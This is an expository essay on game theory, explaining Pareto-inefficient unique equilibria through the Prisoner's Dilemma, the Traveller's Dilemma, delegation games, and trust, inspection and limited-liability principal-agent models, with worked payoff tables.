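# Pareto-inefficient unique equilibria in delegation and principal-agent games

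## What is an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its usual prediction is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Some games have only one equilibrium, and every player would prefer another outcome that the rules allow. Economists call such an equilibrium Pareto-inefficient, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.

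In delegation games, people have someone or something else act for them but bear the consequences themselves. Owners hire managers, governments send negotiators, and some people now use programs. Better agents might eliminate a bad equilibrium, or delegation itself might create one, and it is hard to tell which without clearly defined terms.

### One table

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the standard definition of a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for what to do. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including sympathy for other players.

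The most familiar example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning one that is better than any alternative whatever the others do. Column has the same payoffs, so defecting is Column's dominant strategy too.

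A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. When both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. When only one player defects, the other can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so that is not an equilibrium either. When both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. It is the only one, even if players can choose at random, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff whatever the other player does.

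An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another feasible outcome makes someone better off and no one worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because the players could get 3 each instead of 1 each. All the other cells are efficient, even the lopsided ones. Starting from 5 for Row and 0 for Column, for example, every change that helps Column makes Row worse off. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard and has nothing to do with fairness. The theory therefore predicts that the players will end up in the only cell that they could both improve on. Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss with welfare regret, the gap between the highest average payoff the principals could reach and the one they get. If Row and Column are the principals, the best average is 3, they get 1, and the regret is 2.

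This argument needs few assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) points out that only the order of the four payoffs matters: being the sole defector beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats being the sole cooperator. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs. Players don't have to be stupid or suspicious to defect. Even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has a reason to defect, and a promise to cooperate changes nothing unless someone can enforce it.

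In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two subjects play an asymmetric version of what is now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times for pennies. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, equilibrium play in every round would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar, and they finished with 40 and 65 cents. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners that May for a lecture at Stanford. In his handout, quoted in Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014), *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?*, a man who alone confesses receives a reward of one unit while his partner is fined two, each is fined one if both confess, and both go free if neither does. The label "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print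 in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

### Why it matters that there is only one

If the lone defector got 2 instead of 5 and the other payoffs in the table stayed the same, a player who expects cooperation would prefer to cooperate, since 3 beats 2. A player who expects defection would still prefer to defect, since 1 beats 0. Both cooperating and both defecting would therefore be equilibria. Two players who got 1 each in this game would have coordinated badly, and a conversation might be enough to fix this, because each would want to cooperate if they believed the other would. A conversation wouldn't help in the original game, because there is no better equilibrium to move to and both players would have a reason to break any agreement to cooperate.

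*Elements of Game Theory* (2015), a tutorial, calls the single equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma stable. It calls the two equilibria in each of three other classic games unstable, because the players disagree about which is preferable. Multiple equilibria can cause trouble even without such disagreement. In the altered table, both players rank the equilibria alike and can still end up at the worse one.

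In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested from one experiment that people who face the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then try to find a better one, "if there is one". A single experiment is weak evidence, but the condition matters. When a game has several equilibria, information, custom or a trusted announcement can move the players to a better one. When it has only one, someone has to change the game's payoffs, the available strategies, the order of moves, or the commitments players can make.

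An equilibrium can be unique without dominance, though the two coincide in a game with two moves each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a third move, "neither". In the payoffs used here, a player who expects the other to choose "neither" gets 5 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting, so defection no longer dominates. But "neither" gives a lower payoff than defecting, whatever the other player does. Once both players rule it out, they are back in the original table, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. This reasoning requires each player to expect the other to rule out "neither", whereas in the original game each player only had to consider their own payoffs.

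### Principals, agents and the order of moves

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, and may be a manager, an official, an employee or a program. A contract sets the terms between them, most importantly how the agent's reward depends on its actions or on the outcome. In a delegation game, the agents make the moves and the outcomes matter to the principals.

Sourbut and colleagues represent such a game with two payoff tables over the same strategies, one for the agents and one for the principals. They simplify by giving each principal exactly one agent and having only the agents act. The agents' payoffs determine the equilibrium, and the principals' payoffs determine whether it is good for the principals.

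Agents' payoffs can differ from their principals' in ways that leave the principals better or worse off. Suppose the principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector's principal gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent values outcomes as their principal does, but also receives a personal bonus worth 3 for cooperating. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting; against a defector, 3 and 1. Both agents therefore cooperate, and the principals get 3 each, before the cost of the bonuses. A principal may still not want to offer the bonus, because if the rival's agent is going to cooperate, the principal gets 5 with an agent who defects. Owners face this kind of choice when they write managers' contracts, so delegation games often have two stages, in which principals choose contracts and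 then agents play.

Games with stages need a stricter idea of equilibrium. John Nash, commenting on the RAND experiment in remarks that Roth reprints, described a strategy in a game of many moves as a "complete program of action", including reactions to what the other player has done. Such a program may contain threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, in which case each loses 1, or share, in which case each gets 1. "Stay out" paired with "fight any entrant" is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, but an incumbent who faced an entrant would share. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one that remains an equilibrium from every point at which play could resume. In this game, the only one is entry followed by sharing.

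To find such an equilibrium in a delegation game, we work backwards, first determining how the agents would play under each possible set of contracts and then which contracts the principals would choose. We start with the agents because a principal cannot count on an agent to do something the agent will have no reason to do when the time comes.

The same reasoning applies to Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds. The last round is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both players defect in it whatever has happened before. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect there too, and so on back to the start. Nash accepted that permanent defection was the only strict equilibrium of the experiment, though he doubted that anyone could reason through a hundred trials. He also noted that when the stopping point is indeterminate, cooperation backed by permanent retaliation is an equilibrium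 as well. The payoffs in each round are the same in both versions, so fixing the last round is enough to make the bad equilibrium the only one.

### Inefficient for whom, and compared with what?

An outcome is inefficient only relative to a particular group of people and a particular set of feasible outcomes. Changing either can change whether the outcome is inefficient, even if everyone behaves the same way.

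Whether an equilibrium leaves everyone worse off depends first on who is counted. The payoff table for Tucker's story leaves out the prosecutor. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García observe that he wants confessions and is in effect bargaining with each prisoner separately, rather than neutrally administering rewards and fines. If he is counted, on the natural assumption that he likes two confessions best, mutual confession becomes Pareto-efficient, because every alternative leaves him worse off. It is inefficient only when the prisoners alone are counted.

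An equilibrium that is worse for every player can still benefit people outside the game. Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma* uses the example of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which exploit their joint market power best when both charge a high price. If each has a reason to undercut the other, both firms make less profit than they could have, and people who buy soft drinks pay less. As an invented example, suppose "defect" in the standard table means charging a low price, and customers gain 6 when both prices are low and nothing when both are high. Competition then lowers the firms' combined payoff from 6 to 2 but raises the total for everyone from 6 to 8. Much of competition law exists to keep firms competing in this way. A result that all owners lose when they delegate to aggressive managers therefore applies only to the owners, and their customers may be better off.

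Whether an equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient depends on which outcomes count as feasible, as well as on whose payoffs count. Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that each choose between two routes. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2, less a congestion penalty of 3 if both take A or 2 if both take B. Whatever the other car does, a car does better on A (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both take A and get 3 each. If the only feasible outcomes are the four combinations of routes, this equilibrium is efficient, because moving one car to B raises the other's payoff to 6 but lowers its own to 2. If the cars can also toss a coin to decide which of them takes A, the equilibrium is inefficient, because each would expect 4 from the toss. Welfare regret is 1 in both cases, since the best average payoff is 4 with or without the coin and the equilibrium average is 3.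 Regret can therefore be positive even when no Pareto improvement is available.

The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above were chosen to avoid this complication. If the players took turns being the lone defector, each would average 2.5, less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation remains the natural target. If the lone defector's payoff were 8, taking turns would average 4 each, and two players who always cooperated would earn less than they could.

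The usual benchmark for contracts is the first best, the outcome that could be achieved if every action were observable and enforceable. An employer who cannot see how hard an employee works cannot write a contract that pays for effort directly, and no court could enforce one. Their contract may therefore fall well short of the first best and still be the best possible given what they can observe and prove.

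## When does a game's only equilibrium fail to be Pareto-optimal?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player has only two moves, but a firm setting a price or an employee deciding how hard to work can choose from a continuous range. For games like these, calculus gives a general reason to expect an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose a player's equilibrium choice lies between the ends of the range. The player's payoff is then at a peak with respect to that choice, so a small move barely lowers it. If the same move affects the other players, its effect on them is roughly proportional to its size. Everyone can therefore gain when each player moves a little in a direction that helps the others.

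### Small changes that help everyone

Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, gives an example in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Each player has an ideal pair of numbers and loses the squared distance between that pair and the pair chosen. Suppose the players are flatmates, and Ann controls the heating dial while Ben controls the lighting dial. Ann would like both dials at 0.2 and Ben would like both at 0.8. Ann sets the heating to 0.2 whatever Ben does, and Ben sets the lighting to 0.8 whatever Ann does. This is the only equilibrium, and each of them loses 0.36, the square of 0.6. With both dials at 0.5, they would lose only 0.18 each. Even if each moved their own dial just 0.01 from the equilibrium towards the other's ideal, both would be better off, because each would lose 0.0001 from their own move and gain 0.0119 from the other's.

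Dubey (1986) proved that this is the normal case. The theorem covers games with two or more players whose payoffs have continuous first and second derivatives. Each player's strategy set can be a line segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and the result extends to other shapes made of smooth pieces. For almost all such payoffs, the game has a finite number of Nash equilibria, and in any efficient one at least one player is at a vertex, a corner of their strategy set. (Ann's corners are 0 and 1.) If an equilibrium is also strong, meaning that no group of players can gain by changing strategies together, then at most one player is away from a corner. "Almost all" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs is enough to remove any exception, and that a game that isn't an exception stays that way under small enough changes.

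The proof works by counting equations. At an equilibrium inside the strategy sets, the derivative of each player's payoff with respect to each of their own choices is zero, which gives as many equations as there are choices. If the equilibrium is also efficient, some weighted sum of the players' payoffs must have a zero derivative in every direction, because otherwise a small joint change would help everyone. This adds at least one equation beyond the number of choices, and payoffs satisfy it only by coincidence. For example, Ann and Ben's equilibrium would be efficient if they disagreed about the lighting but wanted exactly the same heating, because Ben would then get everything he wants, but even a slight disagreement about heating would make it inefficient again.

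An efficient equilibrium at a corner can be more robust. If both flatmates wanted more heat than the dial allows, Ann would turn it up to 1, and Ben would have the best combination available to him. Small changes in what either of them wants would not alter this outcome. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* reports a related result, that equilibria also tend to be inefficient in markets with a finite number of traders.

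An equilibrium at a corner can still be inefficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect with certainty, so both are at corners, yet the outcome is inefficient. For games with a finite number of moves, we have to look at how the payoffs lead to the equilibrium.

### Four routes to a single bad equilibrium

**When both players have a dominant strategy**, the equilibrium is inefficient if the harm each does to the other outweighs what each gains. Suppose that taking something adds *g* to the taker's payoff and subtracts *h* from the other player's, whatever the other player does. If *g* is positive, both players take, and each ends up with *g* − *h*. If neither took, each would get 0. When *g* is 2 and *h* is 3, each loses 1 by following the dominant strategy, but when *g* is 3 and *h* is 2, each gains 1 and the equilibrium is efficient, even though the players harm each other.

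A mediator can't help in such a game. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted third party privately recommends a move to each player, and each does best by following the recommendation if the others do. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* shows that mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because nobody would follow a recommendation to cooperate.

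**Only one player has a dominant strategy.** Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe a Temptation Game of this kind. Player 2 manages a resource that Player 1 uses. Player 1 can take as much of it as possible or refrain, and Player 2 can control access or leave it free. With simpler payoffs than theirs, and Player 1's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

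| | Control | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Taking is better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and controls access, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Player 2 would prefer to leave access free if Player 1 were going to refrain, so a binding promise from Player 1 alone would fix the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who alone made a binding promise to cooperate would be exploited.

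**Players rule out moves round by round.** Basu (1994) took this reasoning much further in *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller, separately, to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, it pays both in full. If they differ, it pays the lower claim plus $2 to the traveller who made it, and the lower claim minus $2 to the other. The table shows what a traveller receives for each of the three highest claims.

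| Other traveller's claim | Claim 100 | Claim 99 | Claim 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 98 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| *k*, if 97 or less | *k* − 2 | *k* − 2 | *k* − 2 |

Claiming 99 pays more than claiming 100 if the other traveller claims 99 or 100, and the same otherwise, so both travellers can rule out 100. Claiming 99 pays more than claiming 98 only if the other traveller claims 100. With 100 ruled out, 98 pays more against a claim of 98 or 99 and the same against any lower claim, so 99 can be ruled out too. After 98 rounds of this, only a claim of 2 is left. In the last round, the travellers choose between 3 and 2, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 each if both claim 3 and 2 each if both claim 2. If their claims differ, the one who claims 2 gets 4 and the other gets 0.

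These eliminations rely on weak dominance, since an eliminated claim sometimes does just as well as the claim that dominates it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the order of elimination can then affect the result. It doesn't here, as we can confirm by checking the equilibrium directly. If the claims differ, the higher claimant gains 2 by matching the lower claim. If both travellers claim the same amount above 2, either gains 1 by claiming 1 less. Similar reasoning about the highest claim either traveller might make rules out equilibria in which they choose at random.

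In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu reports that most people claim 100 or a number close to it, rather than the equilibrium claim of 2. He explains that he designed the game partly to contest economists' narrow view of rational behaviour. Moro, Auday and Tohmé observe that even experts in game theory usually reject the equilibrium claim when playing each other. A long chain of eliminations is therefore a poor basis for predicting a bad outcome. Each round requires a traveller to trust the other's reasoning one step further, and misplaced trust can greatly reduce the traveller's payoff. Against someone who claims 100, a claim of 2 earns 4 and a claim of 99 earns 101. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't carry this risk, because it is the best response whatever the other player does.

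**The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.** A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to moves, whereas a pure strategy picks one move for certain. Suppose a penalty of 2 lowers Player 1's payoff for taking under control in the Temptation Game from 1 to −1. Player 1 now wants to take only if access is free, and Player 2 wants to leave access free only if Player 1 refrains. In every cell, one of them would rather switch, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

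In the only equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between their two moves. Control gives Player 2 a payoff of 1 whatever Player 1 does, while free access gives 2 if Player 1 refrains and 0 if Player 1 takes. Player 2 is therefore indifferent when Player 1 takes half the time. Likewise, Player 1 is indifferent when Player 2 controls half the time, and expects 1 from either move. The penalty has halved how often Player 1 takes, but both players' expected payoffs are the same as before. A harsher penalty would help only Player 1. If the payoff for taking under control falls to −3, Player 2 controls a quarter of the time and Player 1's expected payoff rises to 1.5, but Player 1 still takes half the time and Player 2 still gets 1. An employer deciding whether to check on an employee who may be shirking faces a game with the same structure.

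Dubey's theorem applies to finite games if we treat the probabilities as the players' choices, so that pure strategies are the corners of each player's choice set. An equilibrium in which every player randomises is therefore inefficient, unless the payoffs happen to take special values.

### Games in which this can't happen

Games of strict opposition are exceptions. Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, uses a penalty kick in which the kicker gets 1 and the goalkeeper −1 if they choose different sides, and both get 0 if they choose the same side. In the only equilibrium, both randomise evenly. This equilibrium and every other outcome are efficient because the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. The same holds for any number of players whose payoffs add up to a constant. Such payoffs are coincidental in Dubey's sense, so a slight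 change would usually make the equilibrium inefficient, though only slightly.

A delegation game's only equilibrium can be Pareto-optimal for the agents but not for their principals when the agents' interests are directly opposed and the principals' are not. For example, two agents who compete for a fixed bonus can't both gain from any change, but the contest might leave both principals worse off than they would be without it.

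Identical interests also rule out the failure. If all players have the same payoffs, nobody can gain by moving away from the best outcome, so it is an equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, that must be it. When there are several, players with identical interests can easily end up at a bad one. Taylor considers two players with *m* moves each and a common payoff drawn at random for every outcome. The probability that a given pure equilibrium is efficient is (2*m* − 1)/*m*², which is 75% with two moves each and only 19% with ten. Whenever an equilibrium is inefficient, the same game has a better one, so the players only have a coordination problem. A game's only equilibrium can be inefficient only if the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

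### How common is it?

According to *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, there are 78 strategically different games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties, and Rapoport, Gordon and Guyer listed them all in 1976.

We can find the games with an inefficient pure equilibrium by placing the equilibrium in the top left cell. Only the bottom right cell can be better for both players, because moving to either adjacent cell would hurt the player who switches. Row must then prefer bottom right to top left and top left to bottom left, but can rank top right anywhere, which allows four rankings. Column also has four possible rankings, so there are sixteen combinations. In nine of them, neither player would want to leave the bottom right cell, so it is a second, better equilibrium. The other seven games have a single, inefficient equilibrium.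 One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other six are three games that each appear twice, with the players' roles swapped.

Four of the 78 games therefore have a single pure equilibrium that is inefficient. In the three besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one player has a dominant strategy. This is also true of the Temptation Game, which is not one of the 78 because Player 2's payoffs include a tie. Another nine games have only one equilibrium, which is mixed. By Dubey's result, it is inefficient for almost any payoffs that fit the rankings, though the loss may be tiny. Together these make thirteen games, or one in six. This proportion counts each type of game once, though some types may come up in real life far more often than others.

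Cohen (1998), in *Cooperation and self-interest*, studied larger games by drawing every payoff independently at random. Taylor reproduces Cohen's formula for the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient when compared with the other pure outcomes. For two players with the same number of moves, it implies these figures:

| Moves per player | Chance that a pure equilibrium is inefficient |
|---|---|
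| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 28% |
| Limit as moves increase | about 40% |

The 11% agrees with the count above, in which 16 of the 144 pairs of rankings that put an equilibrium in the top left cell make it inefficient. But in nine of those 16 cases the game also has a better equilibrium, so Cohen's percentages overstate how often a game's only equilibrium is inefficient. The percentages also leave out games with no pure equilibrium, which are common. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* cites a proof by Goldberg and colleagues that the chance of a two-player random game having at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as the number of moves grows. In the remaining 37%, both players randomise in every equilibrium, and the equilibria are again usually inefficient.

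Taylor reports that if the number of moves stays fixed, the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient approaches one as the number of players grows. An improvement has to suit everyone, and when payoffs are independent, an outcome that suits every player better is very unlikely to exist in a large group. Real payoffs are rarely independent. If a thousand households pollute the same lake, almost all of them would prefer that everyone stop.

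### How large can the loss be?

The usual measure of this inefficiency is the price of anarchy, which Sourbut and colleagues credit to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. It is the highest total payoff the players could achieve, divided by their total payoff in the worst equilibrium. It equals 3 (6 divided by 2) in the original Prisoner's Dilemma table, 2 in the Temptation Game, and 50 (200 divided by 4) in the Traveller's Dilemma.

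The price of anarchy is a ratio, so it is only meaningful if the payoffs have a natural zero. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 2 without changing anyone's choices, whereas welfare regret, which is a difference, stays at 2. Neither positive regret nor a price of anarchy above 1 proves that an equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient.

Travel time has a natural zero, and because lower is better, the price of anarchy is the equilibrium total divided by the lowest possible total. Suppose many drivers can take a long road, which always takes an hour, or a short road, which takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour driving. If half the drivers took the long road, they would still spend an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average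 would be 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

If the delay on the short road instead rises with the tenth power of traffic, everyone still takes it and still spends an hour. If a fifth of the drivers switched to the long road, the rest would get through in about 6 minutes and the average would fall to about 17 minutes, which gives a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the delay gets steeper, so it can be bounded only by restricting the steepness.

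Without such restrictions, the loss can be arbitrarily large even in the smallest games. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player *M*, a lone defector gets *M* + 1, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. For any *M* above 1, defecting is dominant and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The price of anarchy is *M* and the welfare regret is *M* − 1. However large *M* is, a player gains only 1 by defecting, so someone able to offer each player slightly more than 1 for cooperating could change both players' choices. Sourbut and colleagues state the general result for delegation games, which is that the principals' regret can be arbitrarily high in the only equilibrium even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and responds optimally to the others.

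## Can one principal and one agent be trapped this way?

A principal and a single agent can have only one equilibrium even though both would prefer another outcome. This can happen even though the principal has no rival and both usually gain if the work goes well. The cause may be that the agent is free to misuse what the principal hands over, that checking on the agent is costly, or that effort is hidden and the agent has no money to lose. In each case, one party would have to make a promise that the other could rely on, but which party varies.

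### A principal who doesn't dare to delegate

Kreps introduced the trust game in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990). A principal first decides whether to delegate, for example by handing over money to invest. If the principal delegates, the agent decides whether to honour the trust or abuse it. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) gives payoffs for the game in which each player gets $10 if the agent honours the trust, while the agent gets $15 and the principal loses $5 if the agent abuses it. Without delegation, both get nothing. The principal's payoff comes first in each cell.

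| | Agent honours | Agent abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Principal delegates | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| Principal doesn't delegate | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the principal delegates, the agent gets 15 by abusing the trust and only 10 by honouring it, so the agent abuses it. The principal foresees this and doesn't delegate, because delegating would mean a loss of 5 and not delegating gives 0. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 0 when both could have had 10.

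The game has other Nash equilibria, but they all lead to the same outcome. If the principal doesn't delegate, the agent never has to act, so any plan is as good as any other. Suppose the agent plans to honour the trust with probability *q*. Delegating then gives the principal 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 1/3. Any plan with *q* at or below 1/3 therefore forms a Nash equilibrium with a principal who doesn't delegate. The principal never delegates in equilibrium, even occasionally, because an agent who might have to act would always choose abuse. The version in *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) has only one Nash equilibrium, because being prepared to honour the trust lowers the agent's payoff if the principal doesn't delegate, which makes abuse better for the agent whatever the principal does.

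Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, treats the trust game as the archetypal case of moral hazard, in which one person's choices affect another who cannot control them. He also points out that it isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The principal has no dominant strategy and would delegate to an agent who was sure to honour the trust. As in the Temptation Game, a binding promise from one side would be enough. The agent has to make it, because if the principal promised to delegate, the agent would abuse the trust. The agent would like to make this promise, because being free to take 15 prevents the agent from earning 10. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, call a game a "generalised trust game" if the second player's ability to commit to a move would leave both players strictly better off than in any Nash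 equilibrium.

A contract can supply the promise if someone can observe and prove what the agent did. Abuse gains the agent 5, so a penalty of more than 5 is enough, provided monitoring costs the principal less than 10. The principal could instead pay a bonus of more than 5 for honouring the trust, if the bonus and monitoring together cost less than 10. James, who surveys these remedies, objects to calling the result trust because the principal is no longer vulnerable to the agent.

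Reputation may sustain trust when a contract can't. Kreps had employment in mind, where the employee has to trust the employer. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that no contract can cover everything that might happen in a job, so the employer decides many things later and the employee has to rely on those decisions being fair. Even an employer who will soon leave has a reason to be fair if the firm's good name is valuable. But this requires a long-lived firm. If both sides know which round is the last, trust fails in that round and then in each earlier one, as cooperation did in Flood and Dresher's game. If there is no last round, honoured trust can be an equilibrium, but so can many other patterns of behaviour, and according to Arce, Kreps found repetition an unsatisfactory solution for that reason.

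The agent might instead act through a computer program whose behavior the principal can pay to predict. Suppose a prediction costs 0.5 and reveals the program's exact move. The method of Kovařík and colleagues then gives an equilibrium in which the program abuses trust one time in ten, while the principal buys a prediction one time in three and otherwise delegates without one. The principal's expected payoff is 8.5 and the agent's is 10. The equilibrium without delegation still exists, but it is no longer unique.

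The benefit disappears if the prediction reveals only the program's probabilities. The agent can then lower the chance of honouring trust to 1/3, the lowest at which a principal who has already paid for a prediction would still delegate. At that chance, delegation is worth nothing to the principal on average, so the principal neither buys the prediction nor delegates.

People trust each other more than this theory predicts. In a common laboratory version, a sender decides how much of an endowment to send, the experimenter usually triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is to send nothing. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that people typically send about half, and do better than they would in equilibrium. The model therefore explains why unprotected delegation is risky better than it predicts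 how often people will take that risk.

### An employer who has to keep checking

In the inspection game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk while their employer chooses whether to inspect. *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment using this game. Suppose the wage is 10, working costs the worker 4 in effort and produces output worth 20, and an inspection costs the employer 2. A worker caught shirking gets no wage. Each pair of payoffs lists the worker's first.

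| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6, 8 | 6, 10 |
| Shirk | 0, −2 | 10, −10 |

As in the Temptation Game with a penalty, no cell is an equilibrium, so each party randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent. Let *p* be the probability of an inspection. The worker always gets 6 from working and expects 10(1 − *p*) from shirking, so the worker is indifferent when *p* is 0.4. Let *s* be the probability of shirking. The employer expects 8(1 − *s*) − 2*s*, or 8 − 10*s*, from inspecting and 10(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 10 − 20*s*, from not inspecting. These are equal when *s* is 0.2. In the only equilibrium, the worker shirks 20% of the time, the employer inspects 40% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 6.

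If the worker always worked and the employer never inspected, the worker would still get 6 and the employer would get 10. Both would be strictly better off if the worker worked nine times in ten and the employer never inspected, since the worker would then expect 6.4 and the employer 8. The equilibrium total is 12, compared with 16 when the worker always works uninspected. Shirking accounts for 3.2 of the difference and the cost of inspections for 0.8.

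Each party's behaviour depends on the other's costs. The probability of shirking is the inspection cost divided by the wage, and the probability of inspection is the effort cost divided by the wage. If effort cost 6, the employer would inspect 60% of the time, but the worker would shirk just as often as before. If inspections cost 1 instead, the worker would shirk only 10% of the time and the employer's payoff would rise to 8, but the worker's would stay at 6.

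Changing the wage doesn't solve the problem. With the original costs, the employer does best at a wage of about 6.3, even though the worker then shirks almost a third of the time. The employer's payoff is then about 7.4, but both parties would still gain from less shirking and less checking.

If the employer committed to inspecting slightly more than 40% of the time, and the worker knew this, the worker would always work and the employer would get about 9.2 instead of 6. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call an inspector who announces and commits to a strategy a leader. Von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016) extends the result to longer games with a limited number of inspections. In these games, the leader uses the same random schedule as an inspector who can't commit, but the other party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

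The employer therefore gains from the commitment itself, since the rate of inspection barely changes. Without the commitment, an employer who expects the worker to work has no reason to pay for an inspection, and the worker knows this. An outsider might solve this by drawing the inspection days by lot and making sure the inspections happen. The worker still gets only 6, so the employer would have to share some of the gain for both to be strictly better off.

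A worker who could commit would gain too. If the employer knew that the worker would shirk slightly less than 20% of the time, inspections wouldn't be worth their cost. The worker would get almost 6.8 and the employer slightly more than 6. But it is hard to see how a worker could prove such a commitment. Leshem, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, notes that earlier work dismissed the idea of an offender moving first because nobody can credibly commit to an illegal act. Leshem still analyses it, for cases in which the enforcer sees the offender's choice before responding.

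### An agent with nothing to lose

Sometimes no inspection can reveal how hard an agent worked, and the principal can pay only for results. Suppose a project earns the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise, and effort costs the agent 24. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs. The agent will accept any contract worth at least zero on average, but the principal can't pay the agent less than zero even if the project fails, a restriction called limited liability.

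Effort raises the project's expected revenue from 40 to 80 at a cost of 24, so it adds 16 to the total surplus. The principal has to offer a bonus *b* for success to induce effort. The agent expects 0.8*b* − 24 with effort and 0.4*b* without, so the bonus must be at least 60. Any payment for failure would only weaken the incentive. The principal would pay the bonus 80% of the time, or 48 on average, and keep 32. The principal keeps 40 by offering nothing, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the principal pays no bonus and the agent makes no effort.

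| | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no effort | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Bonus of 60, effort | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Enforceable effort for a flat payment of 30 | 50 | 6 | 56 |

The bottom row shows one of many ways to divide the first best, and both parties prefer it to the equilibrium. They can't reach it because the agent can't make a binding promise to work. With such a promise, the principal would have to cover only the agent's effort cost of 24. Without it, the principal has to pay 60 for every success to motivate effort, because nobody can tell which successes are due to effort. The project would succeed 40% of the time anyway, so this adds 24 on average and doubles the expected payment to 48.

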